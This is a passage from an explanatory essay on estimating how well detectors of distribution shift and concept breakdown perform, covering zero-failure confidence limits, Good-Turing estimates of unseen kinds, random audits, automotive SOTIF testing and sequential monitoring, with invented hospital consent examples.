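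| Data | 10 new inputs | 20 new inputs | 50 new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Camelyon17 | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart disease | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

Detectron's advantage with ten tissue images or patients is impressive, since a hospital could learn of a problem within days instead of weeks. On CIFAR-10.1, the gain at the two smaller batch sizes is within the margin of error. The table covers only three shifts, all harmful, and each rate comes from 100 random batches of a single shift.

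Ginsberg and colleagues prove a theorem that uses disagreement to show that the inputs have changed, but not that the change is harmful. The theorem also requires new inputs that were not used to train the disagreeing classifiers. The practical test trains the classifiers and measures their disagreement on the same whole batch, because splitting ten inputs would leave too few. Ginsberg and colleagues add that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the original classifier comes from too limited a set of rules, as with the large point at 0.3.

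Like the theory behind it, Detectron assumes that the right answer for each input stays fixed. Ginsberg and colleagues write that this kind of shift, where only the inputs change, is the only kind anyone can identify without labels. Detectron would therefore be equally likely to raise an alarm at either of the two hospitals with identical records.

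## What a record of caught changes says about the next one

No theorem yet covers a concept like consent inside a large model, so developers have to judge a detector by its record. From the changes it caught, they infer that it will probably catch the next one. The tested changes are a sample, and its size is the number of kinds of shift it contains, not the number of images or prompts. How much a developer can infer depends on that number and on how the testers chose the kinds.

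### A perfect record on a few kinds

Suppose testers draw K kinds of shift independently, from the same source that future kinds will come from, and the detector catches them all. Catching a kind might mean flagging at least 90% of its cases. If the detector would miss a share q of all the kinds from that source, its chance of a perfect record is (1 − q)^K. The 95% upper limit on q is the miss rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

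(1 − q)^K = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Kinds tested, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that caught all five kinds of shift in BROAD could therefore still miss almost half of all kinds. With ten kinds tested, a single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 26% to 39%.

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has never yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n as an upper limit on the risk of a complication that none of n patients has had. This shortcut is meant for n above 30. For five kinds of change, all caught, it would give a limit of 60%, so testers with short lists need the exact formula.

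The best guess for a miss rate is lower than its upper limit. If a developer starts by treating all miss rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, five catches in a row put the chance of missing the next kind at 1/7, or 14%. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 8%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, and prefer one that uses whatever is already known. For splintering detectors, this would include the many cases in which a detector did well on several kinds of outlier and badly on the next. Winkler and colleagues also warn that cautious limits can backfire when used in further calculations. One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that combining several limits compounds their pessimism.

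The result also depends on what counts as a kind. SAIL-ON's later Monopoly evaluation had about 60 novelties in nine categories. A perfect record there would give a limit of 5% if each novelty counted as a separate kind, 28% if each category did, and 95% if all the novelties counted as one kind, "a change to a board game".

### Why more images don't help

Another 10,000 images of the same shift barely improve an estimate of how well a detector does across kinds.

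Let τ be the standard deviation of the detection rate between kinds, and σ² the average variance of single results within a kind. With n images from each of K kinds, the variance of the measured average is

τ²/K + σ²/(Kn)

More images per kind shrink only the second term. Suppose a detector's detection rate averages 80% across kinds, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 0.12. With 100 images from each of five kinds, the average has a standard error of 9.1 points. With 10,000 images from each, the standard error is still 8.9 points. Spreading the original 500 images over 20 kinds would reduce it to 4.7 points.

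### How the testers chose the kinds

The limit holds only if the test kinds resemble a random draw from future kinds. Testers usually pick kinds that they can name and find data for. Suppose half of future kinds fit that description, and the detector catches all of those but none of the others. If testers use only kinds that fit, the detector's record will be perfect however many they test. After 59 kinds, the formula puts the limit on the miss rate at 5%, but the true rate is 50%.

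If the testers knew that a share d of future kinds could never have entered their sample, they could correct the formula's limit, q, to (1 − d)q + d. With ten kinds and d = 0.5, the corrected limit is 63%. But test results contain no information about d, so the testers would have to guess it.

Choosing a detector by its results causes a similar problem. A detector that misses 45% of kinds of change has a 5% chance of catching five in a row. If a team tries 20 such detectors and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one catches all five. The team should then test the detector it chose on kinds of change that it didn't use to choose it.

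### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A log of real surprises can help estimate how many of the next ones will be of new kinds. The method goes back to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists use it to estimate how often further samples will contain previously unseen genetic variants.

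Here is an invented log of 40 occasions on which a hospital's concept of consent broke down.

| Times the kind appears in the log | Number of kinds | Surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| Four times | 3 | 12 |

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of surprises so far. Here, that gives 12/40 = 0.30.

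This works because we can compare each surprise in the log with the other 39 and see whether its kind appears among them. Twelve kinds were seen only once, so 30% of the surprises would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by no more than 1/n, or 2.5 percentage points here.

Suppose 70% of breakdowns are of familiar kinds, the detector catches 95% of those, and its rate on new kinds is unknown. Familiar kinds contribute 0.70 × 95% = 66.5 points to its overall detection rate. New kinds add between 0 and 30 points, depending on how many it catches, so the overall rate lies between 66.5% and 96.5%. Further tests on familiar kinds could barely narrow this range.

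The estimated 0.30 chance of a new kind is uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the estimate at about 0.61/n to 0.62/n, where n is the number of surprises. For 40 surprises, that is a typical error of about 12 percentage points. If the true chance were 0.42, the detector's overall rate could be as low as 55%. The relative error can be much worse when new kinds are rare. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator is consistent in relative error for every possible source.

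The tester also has to decide which surprises count as the same kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to deployed machine-learning systems, calls defining the kinds a key step. Suppose one of the kinds seen four times is "new laboratory test". If the tester treats the four tests as separate kinds, there are 16 kinds seen once, and the estimate rises to 0.40 although nothing in the hospital has changed.

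Looking further ahead is harder. The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds will appear in later surprises. If t is the number of later surprises divided by the number already logged, and Φ_k is the number of kinds seen k times, the prediction is

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

For the next 20 surprises, t is 0.5 and the formula predicts about five new kinds. It predicts six for the next 40 and −198 for the next 120, which is impossible. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimator works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that.

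All these estimates treat the log as a random sample of breakdowns. But the log contains only the breakdowns that somebody noticed, so it omits any kind that staff always overlook. The events available for backtests have the same limitation.

### Auditing the cases that the detector let pass

A random audit can find breakdowns that neither the detector nor the staff noticed. The hospital randomly selects cases that the detector did not flag, and people check whether the concept still applied in each. The share of breakdowns in this sample estimates the share among all unflagged cases. This is the only direct way to estimate what a detector misses in use, and it doesn't require a list of the kinds of shift that might occur.

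The difficulty is the number of cases the hospital would have to audit. If one unflagged case in 10,000 is a breakdown, the chance that n random cases contain none is 0.9999^n, which falls to 5% at n = 29,956. The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breakdown. If it finds none, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At five minutes each, the audits would take 2,500 hours.

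An audit that finds no missed breakdowns may still leave the detection rate very uncertain. Suppose a hospital makes a million consent decisions a year. The detector flags 5,000 of them, and staff confirm that 80 are breakdowns. If the hospital audits 30,000 of the other 995,000 cases and finds no breakdowns, the detector could still have missed nearly 100, which would put its detection rate as low as about 45%. To show that the rate is at least 90%, the hospital would have to audit about 280,000 unflagged cases and find no breakdowns.

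A hospital could save work by auditing some cases more often, such as those that scored just below the threshold, and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. This helps if missed breakdowns tend to have fairly high scores. Every case still needs some chance of an audit, because a breakdown that looks ordinary, like the blood test that reveals facts about a patient's sisters, would have a low score.

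The auditors also have to recognise breakdowns. If they recognise only half, 30,000 clean audits show only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, and if they recognise none, the audits show nothing about the rate. An auditor who reads the same consent forms as the detector will approve the blood test too, because the signed form is in order, but one who calls the patient and explains what the laboratory can now read might get a different answer. The hospital could measure how many breakdowns the auditors recognise by slipping in known ones, but somebody would have to think of those first, so the result might not apply to unforeseen breakdowns.

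### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers have worked on a similar problem for years, because nobody can list every situation an automated car will meet. The international standard on the subject, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, for instance because a sensor is too limited or the specification has a gap. One of ISO's examples is a car that can't process an uncommon road sign because the specification doesn't include it.

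The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not (*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, 2023). Developers try to shrink the area of unknown hazardous scenarios. They evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, but they need statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024).

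An example in the standard's annex works out how much testing this takes. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examine it in detail. If R is the highest tolerable rate of a hazardous behaviour, the car must drive without showing that behaviour for

−ln(1 − α)/R

where α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence this is about 3/R, the surgeons' shortcut again. With invented numbers, suppose the public tolerates one injury per 10 million hours. Showing this directly would take about 30 million hours without an injury. If only one in 1,000 instances of sudden braking injures anyone, the tolerable rate of sudden braking is one per 10,000 hours, and about 30,000 hours of driving without it are enough.

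The saving depends on the figure of one in 1,000. Putze and colleagues object that the standard's example assumes such figures are known from field data and don't depend on the car. The example also leaves out other behaviours that could cause the same injury. Their own formula adds up the risk over every combination of triggering condition, behaviour and event that could lead to the injury, such as ice falling from a truck and the car swerving to avoid it. But it assumes injuries happen only through combinations that somebody has identified, so an unlisted condition adds nothing to the total.

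Other researchers have tried to estimate how much remains undiscovered. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort drone recordings of German highway traffic into categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen probability and simulated random draws until every category, including the imaginary one, had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios they needed to draw for a 95% chance of seeing every category.

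| Known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | New category: 1 in 10,000 | New category: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training data contained 9,841 scenarios. By the 1-in-1,000 standard, this is more than enough if they are sorted into 64 categories, but less than a third of what is needed if they are sorted into 128. Roßberg and colleagues say they have no reliable way to find the right number of categories.

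They also call the figures approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their formula required. Some are slightly too low. Seeing a 1-in-100,000 category with 95% probability takes 299,572 draws even if it is the only category that matters. A larger problem is that the team balanced the data so that changing lane to the left, changing lane to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. The method relies on the categories' frequencies, which therefore differ from those on a real highway.

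Even with perfect data, the calculation would cover only one new category at a time. A thousand undiscovered categories could each have a probability of 1 in 20,000 and together make up 5% of driving. The Good-Turing method estimates that total.

Another approach describes scenarios with tags chosen by experts. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes between covering everything relevant in the recorded data and covering everything relevant in the conditions the car is designed for. A database can cover the recordings well and still lack snow if nobody drove in winter. Roßberg and colleagues object that tags can't reveal a scenario that no tag describes. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for such gaps by testing whether certain scenes turn up as unusual more often than chance would explain, and attributes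 the excess to a triggering condition missing from the model.

Carmakers have a large advantage over anyone testing a detector for consent, because people usually agree on whether a crash injured someone. But the standard also relies on values. It defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which assumes that people can use those concepts to decide which risks are acceptable. Putze and colleagues point out that what society demands, what engineers intend and what the specification states can all differ.

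### When the source itself changes

Every estimate so far assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. That assumption can fail because a new law or a new laboratory machine can produce kinds of breakdown that could not have occurred when the hospital compiled its log. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) compare this type of ignorance to a model of two planets that fails because of a third planet nobody knew about. More measurements of the two known planets make the model more precise, but they don't add the missing one. Gansch and Adee argue that designers can never completely disregard such ignorance in an open environment, and that safeguards built into the system hardly cope with it. They think observing the system in use works better.

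A system can also change what it encounters. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car that prefers highways and so drives behind trucks more often. Its chance of meeting falling ice depends partly on its route planning. In a hospital, staff might learn which wording on a form triggers the detector and stop using it. Familiar breakdowns would then become rarer in the log, while those the detector can't detect would continue.

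Sequential monitoring, which updates its result after every audited case, does not need a stable source. Suppose the hospital tolerates one breakdown per 10,000 unflagged cases and wants to detect a rise to one per 1,000. It starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991, after each clean audit and by 0.001/0.0001 = 10 after each breakdown. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Two breakdowns within the first 1,789 audits are enough to trigger the alarm.

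If the chance of a breakdown is exactly 1 in 10,000, the score stays the same on average. If the chance is lower, the score tends to fall. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audits continue. The rate may vary in any way, as long as each audited case has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a breakdown, given everything that came before.

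But a long quiet period makes this test slow to react. After 10,000 clean audits the score is about 0.0001, and it would take six breakdowns in quick succession to reach 20. The hospital can prevent this by never letting the score fall below 1. It then has to accept occasional false alarms, but it can control how often they occur by setting the threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 audits apart on average, which is 20 weeks at 500 audits a week.

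At this setting, a tenfold rise in the breakdown rate would typically take about three months to trigger an alarm. If the hospital handles a million cases a year, the detector would have missed roughly 250 breakdowns by then. More audits would shorten the delay, but an alarm always comes after some breakdowns have happened and an auditor has recognised them.
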